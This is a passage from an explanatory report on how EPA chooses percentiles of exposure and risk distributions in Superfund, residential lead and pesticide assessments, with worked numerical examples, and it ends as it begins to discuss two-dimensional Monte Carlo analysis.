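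The most striking result, for adults who swallow soil, needs some caution. EPA's estimate was more than four times the highest value in the simulation. But the simulation capped an adult's intake at 50 milligrams of soil a day, with at most half from the contaminated area, so the most anyone could swallow was 25 milligrams of contaminated soil a day, compared with EPA's 100. This difference in inputs accounts for a factor of four before any compounding. If the simulation's limits are right, EPA's inputs describe an impossible person, which the RME was supposed to prevent, but if the limits are too low, the simulation exaggerates the problem.

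Using the upper confidence limit for the concentration can push the estimate higher still. In the well example, the limit was 10 micrograms per litre and the sample mean was 8. If 8 is the true average, using the limit raises everyone's estimated risk by a quarter. With the Oak Ridge distributions for groundwater, that moves the RME estimate from about the 98th percentile of the true risks to about the 99th.

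Viscusi and Hamilton recalculated the risks from swallowing soil and groundwater at 141 Superfund sites. These routes made up 40 per cent of the exposure routes that EPA had assessed. For 67 sites they also had average concentrations, so they could compare EPA's approach with one that used mean values for intake, length of stay and concentration. They used the highest ingestion risk at each site.

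| Measure at the 67 sites | EPA's approach | Mean values |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the site risks | 0.038 | 0.0019 |
| Median of the site risks | 0.0019 | 0.00011 |
| Sites above 10⁻⁴, where action is generally warranted | 94% | 54% |
| Sites between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴ | 5% | 43% |
| Sites below 10⁻⁶ | 1% | 3% |

The average risk was 20 times higher under EPA's approach, and the median about 17 times higher. A related article, *Conservative Versus Mean Risk Assessments* (Viscusi, Hamilton and Dockins, 1997), reports a ratio of 27 from an analysis of the 141 sites. It also reports that if EPA used mean values, cleanup would become discretionary at more than 40 per cent of the sites now requiring it.

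These ratios are larger than the ratios of EPA's own RME to CTE estimates would be, because the researchers also replaced the cautious concentration estimate with an average one. They show how far the RME is from the mean but not its percentile, which depends on how widely exposures vary at each site.

Viscusi and Hamilton ran Monte Carlo simulations of risk for 86 sites. At nearly two-thirds of them, the highest ingestion risk calculated under EPA's guidelines fell in the 99th percentile of the simulated distribution. The simulations varied chemical concentrations as well as exposure inputs, so the percentiles do not reflect only differences between people. The result is still close to what the derivation predicts for two high inputs.

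Whether the 99th percentile is too high depends on the target. Burmaster and Harris took their target, the 90th to the 95th percentile, from EPA's policy, and most of these estimates were above it. EPA's 2001 guidance extends the RME range to the 99.9th percentile, which includes an estimate at the 99th. A point estimate may fall at the 95th percentile or the 99th without anyone having chosen that percentile. Where assessors have computed the whole distribution, officials can choose the percentile themselves.

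## How does a risk manager choose between the 90th and the 99.9th percentile?

Under EPA's 2001 guidance, the risk manager, who decides what to do about a site, starts at the 95th percentile of the risk distribution and may move down if the assessment probably overstates the risk, or up if it may understate it. EPA lists many reasons for moving but gives no formula for how far. The guidance isn't binding, so officials may depart from it at a particular site, and anyone may object to its use there.

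### Where the range comes from

The range comes from EPA's *Guidelines for Exposure Assessment* (1992), which applied to the whole agency, not just Superfund. According to the 2001 guidance, the 1992 guidelines put the "high end" of exposure between the 90th and 99.9th percentiles and treat the 99.9th as a bounding estimate, a deliberately extreme figure that few if any real exposures should exceed. EPA adopted the same limits for the RME.

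EPA had introduced standard terms such as "high end" because people were comparing risk estimates that described different things. In a text reprinted by the National Academies, the agency explained that many people confused a one-in-a-million risk for an average person with a one-in-a-million risk for the most exposed person. If the average person's risk is one in a million, the most exposed person's may be far higher.

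In separate instructions on describing risk, EPA described the high end more loosely, as "conceptually, above the 90th percentile", and said that this did not set precise limits. It told assessors to give a plausible estimate for people at the upper end, and not to call a bounding estimate or a worst case "high end". By that wording, a 99.9th percentile that serves as a bounding estimate is outside the high end, whereas in the 2001 guidance it is the top of the range.

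EPA cites a different source for the 95th percentile, a 1997 report by a presidential and congressional commission on risk assessment, which identified it as a suitable description of high-end exposure. The agency recommends it as a starting point "in most cases" but doesn't explain why 95 is better than, say, 93 or 97.

EPA's *Guidelines for Human Exposure Assessment* (2019) replaced the 1992 guidelines. The Superfund programme has kept its 2001 guidance, including the range it took from the 1992 guidelines.

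### The steps at one site

Suppose that 2,000 people live around an old timber-treatment yard, where the soil contains an average of 100 milligrams per kilogram of a chemical that causes cancer. (The site and its figures are invented.) The official would work through five steps:

1. **Obtain the distribution.** After the usual point estimate, the assessors run a simulation. They write a plan for it, which EPA reviews before they begin.
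2. **Read the risk at the 95th percentile.**
3. **Compare it with the level of concern.** For a decision about whether to act, this is generally 10⁻⁴.
4. **Consider whether facts about the site justify a different percentile.**
5. **Explain the choice.** In the preface to the guidance, EPA quotes a 1995 memo by Carol Browner, then head of the agency, which commits it to disclosing the assumptions and policies behind its decisions.

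At the timber yard, the risks follow a lognormal distribution with a median of 5 × 10⁻⁶ and a geometric standard deviation of 3. The second figure means that about two-thirds of residents have a risk between one-third of the median and three times the median. The risk at any percentile is:

Risk = median × 3ᶻ

Here z is the number of standard deviations between the middle of a bell curve and the chosen percentile. For the 95th percentile, z is 1.645, which gives a risk of 3.0 × 10⁻⁵.

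| Percentile | z | Added lifetime cancer risk | Residents with a higher risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50th | 0 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 |
| 90th | 1.282 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 200 |
| 95th | 1.645 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 100 |
| 99th | 2.326 | 6.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 20 |
| 99.9th | 3.090 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 |

The mean is about 9 × 10⁻⁶, well above the median, because a small number of high risks pull it up.

At the 95th percentile the risk is less than a third of 10⁻⁴, so EPA would generally not act. It would generally not act at the 90th or 99th either. At the 99.9th, however, the risk exceeds 10⁻⁴ and there is a case for action. The risk crosses that limit at about the 99.7th percentile, so only about six of the 2,000 residents have a risk above it.

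An official can avoid some arguments over the percentile by first checking the risks at both ends of the range. The percentile affects the decision to act only if the level of concern lies between the risks at the 90th and the 99.9th percentiles, which here are 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ and 1.5 × 10⁻⁴. If the official had set the level at 10⁻⁵, the risk at every percentile in the range would exceed it, and the choice of percentile would affect only how clean the soil had to be.

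### Reasons for moving from the 95th percentile

As a general rule, EPA lets a risk manager choose a lower percentile, such as the 90th, if there is enough site information to show that the risk estimates are much more likely to be too high than too low. This can happen when assessors have combined several cautious inputs. The risk manager may choose a higher percentile, such as the 98th or 99th, if the estimates may be too low or if their accuracy is substantially uncertain.

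These tests are not equally demanding. An official needs good evidence to move down, but doubt is enough to move up.

The table shows the specific factors EPA lists. EPA gives a direction for only some of them, and the directions for the rest follow from the general rule.

| Factor | Example | Effect on the percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure data from elsewhere | Assessors assume 250 working days a year, but railway workers at the site are there for only 100 | Lower |
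| Exposure data that miss a local practice | Assessors test fish fillets, but residents also eat the organs, where some metals collect | Higher |
| Habits and culture | Subsistence fishing or hunting, home-grown produce, contaminated traditional foods or medicines, containers that leach into food, hobbies | Higher, if the assessment omits them |
| Age and sensitivity | Many children, or people with exposure from other sources | Higher, if the assessment omits them |
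| Access to the contamination | Steep slopes, grass cover, deep contamination, fences or concrete | Lower, although temporary barriers may not last |
| Use of the land | People spend more or less time in the contaminated part than assessors assumed | Higher or lower |
| Absorption by the body | The metal is in a form that the body absorbs poorly | Lower |
| Water supply | Hardness of the water, or pipes with lead solder | Higher or lower |
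| Measurements in people | Lead in blood, arsenic products in urine, dioxins in fat | Lower if levels are normal, higher if they exceed what the model predicts |
| Fit of the toxicity value | The value comes from healthy workers, but the site has residents of all ages | Higher |
| Nature of the harm | The effect is severe or irreversible, risk rises steeply at low doses, or the chemical persists or builds up in the food chain | Higher |
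| Statistical confidence | There is a wide margin of error around the estimated percentile | Higher, or collect more data |

Several of these factors may apply at once, some favoring a higher percentile and others a lower one. In EPA's example, a heavy metal contaminates the soil of a residential area, and the risks in the RME range overlap the acceptable risk range. The soil sampling was well designed, the body absorbs little of the metal in this form, grass covers every yard, and tests on residents are normal. But the assessors used national data for the two inputs that affect the result most. EPA concludes that the assessment probably overstates the risk, and that the official could choose the 95th percentile or a lower one.

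The test results and the low absorption are good reasons to think the estimate is too high. The grass is a weaker reason, because a future owner may dig it up, and EPA lists ground cover among the temporary barriers. Good soil sampling makes the estimate more reliable but doesn't suggest it is too high. EPA doesn't say how much weight to give each of these facts, so another official could reasonably stay at the 95th percentile.

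An official may also count the same concern twice. Scientists usually set toxicity values low enough, or slope factors high enough, to protect the most sensitive people. If they have already allowed for children's sensitivity, an official who chooses the 99th percentile for the same reason is allowing for it twice. Choosing it because children swallow more soil is different, because that affects their exposure. EPA advises officials to ask how much protection the toxicity value already gives.

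### When to change the inputs instead

Changing the percentile is a crude way to correct for errors in the inputs, because many of those errors are larger than the resulting change in the risk estimate. At the timber yard, moving from the 95th percentile to the 90th lowers the RME risk by a third, and moving from the 95th to the 99th roughly doubles it.

Suppose the assessors assumed that railway workers are exposed 250 days a year, when the true figure is 100. Risk is proportional to the number of days, so every risk in the distribution is 2.5 times too high. The correct 95th percentile is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. This is the 79th percentile of the uncorrected distribution, so even the 90th is too high. Correcting the number of days and reading the 95th percentile again is better than choosing a lower percentile.

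The same is true of a group with unusually high exposure. Suppose that 200 of the 2,000 residents eat vegetables from their gardens, which the assessment left out, and that this makes their risks four times as high. EPA allows assessors to treat such a group as a population in its own right. The results depend heavily on whether they do:

| Population | Risk at the 95th percentile |
|---|---|
| All residents, with the vegetables left out | 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
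| All residents, with the vegetables included | 4.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| The 200 gardeners alone | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ |

An official who uses the 95th percentile every time has a case for action when considering the gardeners separately, but not when considering the whole population.

### From a percentile to a cleanup concentration

The percentile also determines the preliminary remediation goal (PRG). If risk is proportional to concentration, the formula for a chosen target risk is:

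PRG = present concentration × target risk ÷ present risk at the chosen percentile

At the timber yard, a target risk of 10⁻⁶ at the 95th percentile gives a cleanup level of 100 × 10⁻⁶ ÷ (3.0 × 10⁻⁵), or about 3.3 milligrams per kilogram.

| Percentile | Target of 10⁻⁶ | Target of 10⁻⁵ | Target of 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90th | 4.9 mg/kg | 49 mg/kg | No reduction needed |
| 95th | 3.3 mg/kg | 33 mg/kg | No reduction needed |
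| 99th | 1.6 mg/kg | 16 mg/kg | No reduction needed |
| 99.9th | 0.67 mg/kg | 6.7 mg/kg | 67 mg/kg |

Between the two ends of the RME range, the goal changes by a factor of about seven, compared with 2.8 in the drinking-water example.

The percentile can matter much more than this when it affects both whether to clean up and how far. An official who uses the 99th percentile finds a risk below 10⁻⁴ and may leave the soil at 100 milligrams per kilogram. One who uses the 99.9th finds a risk above 10⁻⁴ and has a reason to act. The cleanup goal then starts from a risk of 10⁻⁶, so the initial target is 0.67 milligrams per kilogram, about 150 times lower than the current level.

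EPA says assessors should not use a simulation later to set the PRG if the original risk assessment relied only on point estimates. A company that dislikes a PRG based on a point estimate therefore can't simply ask for a simulation at that stage.

### Why EPA prefers to calculate forwards

Assessors can also run a simulation backwards from a target risk to a concentration, as the formula above does. Each draw gives the concentration at which one hypothetical person would have exactly the target risk, and the whole run gives a distribution of concentrations. Highly exposed people reach the target risk at lower concentrations, so the percentiles reverse. The 95th percentile of risk corresponds to the 5th percentile of concentration, and the RME range corresponds to the 0.1st to the 10th.

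EPA accepts this when the concentration and the target risk are both single numbers, but it generally recommends repeated forward calculation. Assessors pick a concentration, run the simulation, and read the risk at the chosen percentile. If the risk is too high, they lower the concentration and run the simulation again. In EPA's example, which covers a harm other than cancer, the target is a hazard index of 1 at the 95th percentile. Four runs, at concentrations between 200 and 1,500 parts per million, give indices between 0.3 and 2.25. A line through the results puts the goal at about 660 parts per million, and the assessors do one more run to check it.

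With the same assumptions, both methods give the same answer. EPA has several reasons for preferring the forward one.

The first is mathematical. Backward calculation can fail when the concentration is itself a distribution. Suppose risk is concentration multiplied by intake, the concentration is either 1 or 3, and intake is either 1 or 2. The possible risks are 1, 2, 3 and 6. If a computer draws a risk and an intake independently and divides the risk by the intake, it can produce concentrations from 0.5 to 6, even though the only actual concentrations are 1 and 3. This happens because it can pair a risk with an intake that could not have produced it, such as a risk of 6 with an intake of 1.

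Backward calculation is also difficult when a chemical moves from soil into groundwater or up a food chain, because models of those processes are hard to reverse. The forward method gives a distribution of risks, which EPA expects the public to understand more easily than a distribution of concentrations.

The last reason is that a PRG is an average over the area where a person spends time, so some spots can stay above it, whereas a crew with a digger needs to know the highest concentration it can leave in any one place. In a worked example from EPA, landscape workers at a 12-acre factory site face a risk from chromium in the soil. To bring the 95th-percentile risk down to 10⁻⁴, the upper confidence limit on the average concentration has to fall from 93 to 33 milligrams per kilogram. The assessors replace the highest measurements, one at a time, with the value for clean soil and recalculate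 the average each time. They find that the company can meet the goal by digging out soil above 100 milligrams per kilogram, which covers about 15 per cent of the site, rather than all soil above 33, which covers 40 per cent.

### Who takes part in the choice

The risk manager, who may be the site's project manager, a more senior official or a team, chooses the percentile. EPA strongly recommends consulting the risk assessor, who knows which inputs are cautious and which are guesses. A toxicologist may need to advise on whether the toxicity value suits the people at the site. Companies liable for the cleanup can do the assessment themselves, but EPA expects to review their plan before they start. EPA also wants local residents to help plan a simulation and to hear how the results affect the decision.

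Residents can influence the percentile. In an example that EPA calls hypothetical, the PRG for plutonium in the soil of a former nuclear site is 200 picocuries (a small unit of radioactivity) per gram, based on the 95th percentile. The community opposes this, and cleanup makes little progress. Residents argue that the assessors did not use local data and underestimated how often and for how many years people are on the land. With the residents' inputs, the PRG would be 75.

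The official could pay for a local survey and recalculate the risk, but after comparing the cost of doing so with the cost of a stricter cleanup, proposes a PRG based on the 99th percentile instead. The residents agree, and work begins.

This was quicker than a survey, and it may have been cheaper overall. But the residents had objected to the inputs, and the official changed the percentile instead. If they were right, the new goal protects fewer than 99 per cent of people to the target level, despite its label. The change also might not give them the concentration they wanted. To lower the goal from 200 to 75, the risk at the 99th percentile must be about 2.7 times the risk at the 95th. At the timber yard the ratio is 2.1, which would lower a goal of 200 only to about 95.

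### Why EPA urges caution near the 99.9th percentile

EPA includes the 99.9th percentile in the range but warns that estimates there may be "neither accurate nor plausible". One problem is that results vary randomly between runs of a simulation. At the timber yard, with 10,000 draws, the typical error from this variation is about 2 per cent at the 95th percentile and about 10 per cent at the 99.9th. Assessors can easily fix this with more draws.

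Data are scarce at the highest percentiles. A survey of a few hundred people shows how much water a typical person drinks, but it includes almost nobody from the top tenth of one per cent, so assessors assume a shape for the distribution. EPA notes that the 95th percentile of risk can change if assessors describe intake with a beta distribution, which has a maximum, instead of a lognormal one, which has none. The difference is usually larger at higher percentiles.

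The timber yard shows how much can depend on such an assumption. In the table below, the median risk stays at 5 × 10⁻⁶ and only the spread changes.

| Geometric standard deviation | Risk at the 95th percentile | Risk at the 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 3.0 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 3.5 | 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ |

At the 95th percentile, the risk is well below 10⁻⁴ for all three spreads. At the 99.9th, it is below 10⁻⁴ for the smallest spread but above it for the other two, so if an official used that percentile, the decision whether to act would depend largely on the assumed spread.

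The highest percentiles can also leave an official with no workable cleanup goal. EPA's graph for the plutonium example shows possible goals, and the target risk is 10⁻⁵. A goal of about 75 picocuries per gram meets the target at the 95th percentile, but at the 99.9th even the strictest goal on the graph, 25 picocuries per gram, does not.

EPA recommends the high end of the range for threatened and endangered species, because harm to a single animal matters. For other wildlife, it generally aims to keep the population stable and accepts that some animals may be harmed. It still advises officials to use the upper part of the distribution, since biologists seldom know how many animals must survive.

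## How has the choice of percentile worked out at actual sites and in other EPA programmes?

The choice of percentile did not affect the decision to clean up at either of the Superfund sites described here, one real and one invented by EPA, because the risk was too high across the whole RME range. EPA has also fixed percentiles in advance, using the 95th for lead in residential soil and generally the 99.9th for a single day's exposure to pesticides in food.

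### The wildlife refuge

The 2001 guidance follows a hypothetical site from the first point estimate to the choice of remedy. The site is a 100-acre former federal facility that will become a wildlife refuge. A carcinogen has contaminated five acres. A fishery biologist will work on those five acres and an ornithologist on the other 95, and both may swallow soil or get it on their skin. The level of concern is a cancer risk of 10⁻⁴.

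| Worker | CTE risk | RME risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ornithologist, outside the spill area | 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Fishery biologist, inside the spill area | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ |

The ornithologist's RME risk is below the level of concern, so the assessors need no further analysis of the outer area. The biologist's is 2.4 times that level. Refuge employees and environmental activists worry about the workers' health, but they also worry that a cleanup could damage habitat and eliminate jobs. They doubt that standard inputs, such as 25 years in the same job, suit this site.

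The assessors therefore run a simulation, which places the biologist's point estimate at the 99th percentile. Time in the job has by far the largest influence on the result. The assessors then survey 20 fishery biologists, who average 14 years in the job, compared with 11.7 in the first simulation, and run the simulation again.

| Percentile | Risk before the survey | Risk after the survey |
|---|---|---|
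| 50th | 5.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 90th | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 95th | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 99th | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 99.9th | 3.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.3 × 10⁻⁴ |

The survey raises the estimated risk at every percentile and the point estimate to 3.1 × 10⁻⁴. The entire RME range is above 10⁻⁴ both before and after the survey, so an official who follows the guidance has a case for action at any percentile in it. If the risks between the 50th and 90th percentiles follow a lognormal curve, that case would disappear only below about the 81st percentile before the survey and the 72nd after it.

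EPA concludes that the risk at the 95th percentile is high enough to justify a decision without more data. The official and the other parties choose to remove the surface soil from the five acres and cover the area with clean fill.

The soil measurements deserved as much attention as the biologists' careers. The 15 samples from the spill area have a mean of 2,372 milligrams per kilogram, but the assessors used the upper confidence limit on the mean, 8,444. A single sample of 21,296 greatly raises both figures. The other 14 average 1,020, less than the 1,247 average outside the spill area.

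If the true average were 2,372, the risk after the survey would be about 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ at the 95th percentile, 9.0 × 10⁻⁵ at the 99th and 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ at the 99.9th. The choice of percentile would then determine whether there was a case for action. The simulation could not show this because it held the concentration fixed and varied only the inputs that describe people. The high sample may have come from a real patch of heavy contamination, but further sampling could have shown how large the patch was and whether all five acres needed new soil.

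### The Hudson River

EPA's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods and Case Studies* (2014) describes an assessment of the Hudson River in New York that was completed in 2000. The river's sediment contains polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), industrial chemicals that accumulate in fish. A preliminary assessment had found that eating fish from the river caused the highest exposure. EPA ran a simulation for anglers because the site was large and complex and the public was very interested in it.

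The assessors first had to estimate how many years people fish there. Superfund assessments usually assume that exposure lasts as long as a person lives in the area, but an angler can move and still fish in the same river, or stay and give up fishing. The assessors combined a statewide survey of anglers with census data on how often people moved in the five counties around the upper river. The resulting median and 95th percentile durations were both longer than the standard values for residence, and the assessors used them in the CTE and RME point estimates.

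| Measure | Point estimate | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer risk, CTE | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 6 × 10⁻⁵ at the 50th percentile |
| Cancer risk, RME | 1 × 10⁻³ | About the same at the 95th percentile |
| Hazard index for a young child, CTE | 12 | 11 at the 50th percentile |
| Hazard index for a young child, RME | 104 | Between the 95th and 99th percentiles |

The RME estimate for cancer was therefore close to EPA's recommended starting point, unlike the estimates for the refuge and for most of the sites that Viscusi and Hamilton simulated. The assessors took the point values for eating fish from the same data as the simulation's main case, so the two sets of results are directly comparable.

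EPA calls the results consistent and reports no change to the remedy because of the simulation. A change was unlikely because the estimated risks were so high. The RME cancer risk was ten times 10⁻⁴, and even the median hazard index for a young child was 11 times the usual limit. The simulation showed that the point estimate was not an impossible extreme, as a company facing a large cleanup bill might otherwise have argued. EPA also says that involving local people early made them more willing to accept the results.

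The assessors repeated the simulation with 72 combinations of assumptions, such as where people fish and how much of the chemical is lost in cooking. At any one percentile, the highest result was somewhat less than 100 times the lowest. The choice of percentile probably mattered less. In a lognormal distribution with the median and 95th percentile in the table, the cancer risk at the 99.9th percentile is about 22 times the risk at the 90th.

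### Lead in the soil around homes

For lead, EPA sets a target level in children's blood instead of using a cancer slope factor or a reference dose. It requires that a child have no more than a 5 per cent chance of exceeding the target, which means that the 95th percentile of predicted blood lead must be no higher than the target. EPA introduced this rule in 1994, and officials do not choose a percentile for each site.

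A computer model predicts blood lead in children under seven from lead in soil, water, food and other sources. Assessors find the soil concentration at which the 95th percentile of the predictions equals the target. When they use national average values for the other sources, this concentration is a screening level, below which a property generally needs no further study. They use data from the site to calculate the preliminary remediation goal (PRG), which may differ from the screening level.

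EPA's *Updated Residential Soil Lead Guidance for CERCLA Sites* (2024) halved the target blood lead level from 10 to 5 micrograms per decilitre, because studies had found harm at lower levels than EPA had recognised in 1994. It set a stricter target of 3.5 where children had another source of lead, such as old pipes or paint. EPA's *Residential Lead Directive for CERCLA Sites* (2025) replaced that guidance and dropped the 3.5 target.

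| Guidance | Target blood lead (µg/dL) | Allowed chance of exceeding it | Soil screening level (ppm) | Soil removal level (ppm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 10 | 5% | 400 | 400 |
| January 2024 | 5, or 3.5 with another source of lead | 5% | 200, or 100 with another source of lead | 200 |
| October 2025 | 5 | 5% | 200 | 600 |

(One part per million, or ppm, of lead in soil is one milligram per kilogram. The 400 ppm removal level comes from NSHHC (2026), a coalition that campaigns for safe and healthy housing, which says it applied for decades before 2024.)

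EPA kept the same percentile throughout and changed the screening level only after changing the target blood lead level, although it could have obtained similar soil levels by changing the percentile. At 200 ppm, the model predicts a typical blood lead level of 2.3 and a 95th percentile of 5. At 100 ppm, the stricter screening level of 2024, the typical level is 1.7 and the target is 3.5 at the 95th percentile. If children's levels are equally spread out in both cases, a target of 5 at about the 99th percentile would give the same screening level.

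EPA raised the removal level, which helps officials identify the most urgent properties, for a different reason. The 2024 guidance used 200 ppm for both screening and removal, which EPA argued gave officials no clear way to decide which properties to deal with first. In 2025 it set the removal level at three times the screening level, as it does for other contaminants. It also said that the 100 ppm screening level was below the background concentration in many cities and old mining areas, and that a single screening level would make decisions faster and more consistent. Neither the screening level nor the removal level is an automatic cleanup goal.

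NSHHC objected that 600 ppm was too high, because officials also use the removal level at newly discovered sites to decide whether residents need immediate protection. It asked EPA to adopt the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's reference value of 3.5 µg/dL as the target everywhere. The dispute is about which blood lead level should trigger concern and how urgently EPA should act, and neither side's case depends on a different percentile.

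When the chance of exceeding the target is 5 per cent, the other 95 per cent of children may still be harmed. EPA acknowledged in 2024 that studies had found effects on children's thinking at blood lead levels as low as 2 micrograms per decilitre, with no sign of a threshold. In the model, the typical child is above that level when the soil contains 200 ppm of lead.

### Pesticides in a day's food

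EPA's pesticide office uses a much higher percentile. By law, it can allow pesticide residues in food only if there is a "reasonable certainty" that they will cause no harm. To assess short-term effects, the office estimates how much of a pesticide people eat in one day. EPA's *Choosing a Percentile of Acute Dietary Exposure* (2000) explains why the office generally compares the 99.9th percentile of those daily exposures with a safe dose.

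The office calculates the safe dose in two steps:

1. It takes the highest dose that caused no observed harm in an animal study and divides it by at least 100. A factor of ten allows for people being more sensitive than the animals, and another ten allows for some people being more sensitive than others. The result is the acute reference dose.
2. It may divide the result again, for instance by ten, to protect infants and children. This gives the population adjusted dose.

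If animals show no harm at 1 milligram per kilogram of body weight, for example, the acute reference dose is at most 0.01. With an extra factor of ten for children, the population adjusted dose is 0.001.

To estimate exposure, the computer combines what a person in a national survey ate on a particular day with residue levels drawn at random from measurements of each food. Each result represents one person on one day, so the same person can be below the 99.9th percentile of pesticide exposure one day and above it the next, whereas each resident at a Superfund site has a single lifetime risk.

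#### From the 95th percentile to the 99.9th

Until 1998, the pesticide office used the 95th percentile with much cruder inputs. It assumed that farmers treated all of every crop they were allowed to use the pesticide on, and that all food from those crops contained the maximum legal residue. Some critics thought the move to the 99.9th percentile greatly tightened the standard. EPA replied with results for one widely used pesticide. The table shows these results as percentages of the acute reference dose.

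| Group | 95th percentile, crude inputs | 99.9th percentile, refined inputs |
|---|---|---|
| US population | 770% | 50% |
| Children aged 1 to 6 | 1,610% | 67% |
| Women aged 20 and over, not pregnant or nursing | 510% | 45% |
| Men aged 20 and over | 480% | 55% |

The pesticide fails by a wide margin at the 95th percentile with crude inputs, but passes at the 99.9th with refined ones. According to EPA, refined assessments almost always give lower exposures. The office still accepts a crude assessment at the 95th percentile if a pesticide passes. If it fails, assessors refine the inputs and use the 99.9th.

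The comparison is good evidence against the claim that the new method is stricter overall. But EPA changed the inputs and the percentile together, so the comparison does not show that the 99.9th percentile is the right choice for refined inputs. With the same refined inputs, the 95th percentile would have been lower still.

#### Too lax, too strict or too uncertain?

Some critics thought even the 99.9th percentile gave too little protection. Nearly all of the roughly 270 million people in the United States at the time ate food that could contain pesticides. If exposure at the 99.9th percentile equalled the safe dose, about 270,000 of them would exceed it each day. The Environmental Working Group, a campaign group, called any policy that protected less than the whole population "inherently flawed".

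EPA gave several reasons why these people would probably come to no harm. Most would exceed the safe dose only slightly, and that dose was usually 100 to 1,000 times lower than one that had caused no observed harm in animals. Some estimates still assumed higher residue levels than those in the food people actually eat. EPA also calculated that a typical person would exceed the safe dose on only one day in 1,000, or once every two to three years. At the 95th percentile, it would be one day in 20.

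The large safety margin is the strongest of these arguments. The average interval is less reassuring because people's diets differ. EPA accepted that some people would exceed the safe dose more often than average, and a child who eats the same fruit every day could be one of them.

In its *Responses to Public Comments* (2000), EPA also rejected the idea that its percentile was the share of people who deserved protection. It aimed to protect everyone, and used the percentile to get a reasonable high-end estimate of exposure. It relied on the cautious safe dose to protect people whose exposure was higher.

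A coalition of farm groups, food processors and chemical companies argued that the policy was too strict because a few unrealistic records of food intake or residues pushed up the highest estimates. EPA answered that unusual values might be genuine, and that it would discard one only if it had good reason to think the value wrong or unsuitable. It added a check that identifies the foods and residues responsible for the highest exposures, so that officials can take it into account if a few doubtful values are driving the result.

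Others thought the data were too sparse for such a high percentile. The survey EPA was using in 2000 had complete three-day records for 11,912 people, or 35,736 person-days. Only about 36 of these would be above the 99.9th percentile. Infants accounted for 606 person-days, of which fewer than one would be above it. The US Department of Agriculture, which ran the survey, warned users not to estimate even the 95th percentile of intake for some rarely eaten foods.

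EPA replied that it was estimating the 99.9th percentile of exposure, not of how much people ate of any one food. Someone who eats an ordinary amount of apple can have a very high exposure if the apple is unusually contaminated. The answer is reasonable when there are many foods and residue measurements, but EPA conceded that the concern might be greater for a pesticide used on a single crop with few measurements. A newer survey, which the office planned to adopt later in 2000, had 2,972 person-days for infants, nearly five times as many.

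#### One percentile for every pesticide

Several commenters objected to choosing the percentile before seeing the assessment. One argued that a simulation shows officials the full range of exposure, and that a fixed percentile makes them ignore most of it. EPA had asked whether to use a sliding scale, with perhaps the 98th percentile for a reversible effect such as mild anaemia and the 99.9th or higher for birth defects. The final policy kept the 99.9th as the general starting point for refined assessments. It is not binding, but the office must explain any departure.

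EPA largely agreed with commenters that the choice was not purely scientific, and described it as a combination of scientific considerations and "societal values and choices". Canada's pesticide regulator, PMRA, later adopted the policy, according to its *Choosing a Percentile of Acute Dietary Exposure as a Threshold of Concern* (2003).

### Why the percentiles differ

The pesticide office gave significant weight to the number of people exposed. Five per cent of the 2,000 residents around the timber yard in the previous section is 100 people, while 5 per cent of the US population in 2000 was 13.5 million. That difference is a reason to use a higher percentile for food, but not the 99.9th in particular. The office would have needed roughly the 99.99996th percentile to leave only 100 people above the safe dose on a given day, and no food survey could support that.

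An official with crude, cautious inputs can use a lower percentile and still get a high estimate, as the pesticide comparison shows, so the percentile alone is a poor measure of how strict a rule is. The safety margin in the limit also matters, but it does not explain why EPA uses a lower percentile for lead than for pesticides. The pesticide limit already has a large margin, whereas EPA knows of no safe level of lead, so on that ground alone lead would seem to need the higher percentile. EPA has responded to new evidence about lead by lowering the target rather than raising the percentile.

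Poor data can be a reason to choose a higher or a lower percentile. Under the Superfund guidance they can justify a higher one, whereas some of the pesticide office's critics wanted a lower one because there were so few records at the top of the distribution. If the assessors have left out a source of exposure, every percentile is too low, and choosing a higher one may partly compensate. If they have too few records to locate the 99.9th percentile, using it makes the estimate less reliable, and the official may do better to use the 95th and add an explicit safety factor.

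## What changes when the spread comes from ignorance and not from differences between people?

When a spread reflects differences between people, someone at the 95th percentile has a higher risk than 95 per cent of the others. When it reflects ignorance, assessors are 95 per cent sure that the true risk is no higher than the 95th percentile. EPA's range from the 90th to the 99.9th percentile applies to differences between people, and the agency has no equally explicit range for ignorance.

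### One curve, two meanings

Suppose two towns each have 2,000 people, and assessors draw the same risk curve for both, with a 95th percentile of 3.0 × 10⁻⁵. In the first town, they know everyone's risk accurately, and the curve shows how much those risks differ. In the second, everyone drinks the same amount of the same water and has the same risk, but nobody knows how strongly the chemical in it causes cancer, so the curve shows what that single risk might be.

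In the first town, 100 people have a risk above 3.0 × 10⁻⁵. In the second, there is a 5 per cent chance that all 2,000 people do and a 95 per cent chance that nobody does. The expected number is 100 in both towns, but an official can find the 100 people in the first town and give them bottled water. The second town has no such group, though research on the chemical could show that the town is safe.

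EPA's *Risk Assessment Forum White Paper* (2014) lists separate questions about variability (differences between people) and uncertainty (ignorance). An official concerned with variability may ask whether a rule will keep 50, 90 or 99.9 per cent of people below a target. An official concerned with uncertainty may ask whether the estimate could be wrong by a factor of 2, 10 or 1,000.

### Two-dimensional Monte Carlo analysis

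Most real assessments involve both kinds of spread. Assessors can separate them with two-dimensional Monte Carlo analysis, which puts one simulation inside another. The outer loop covers what the assessors do not know, and the inner loop covers how people differ.

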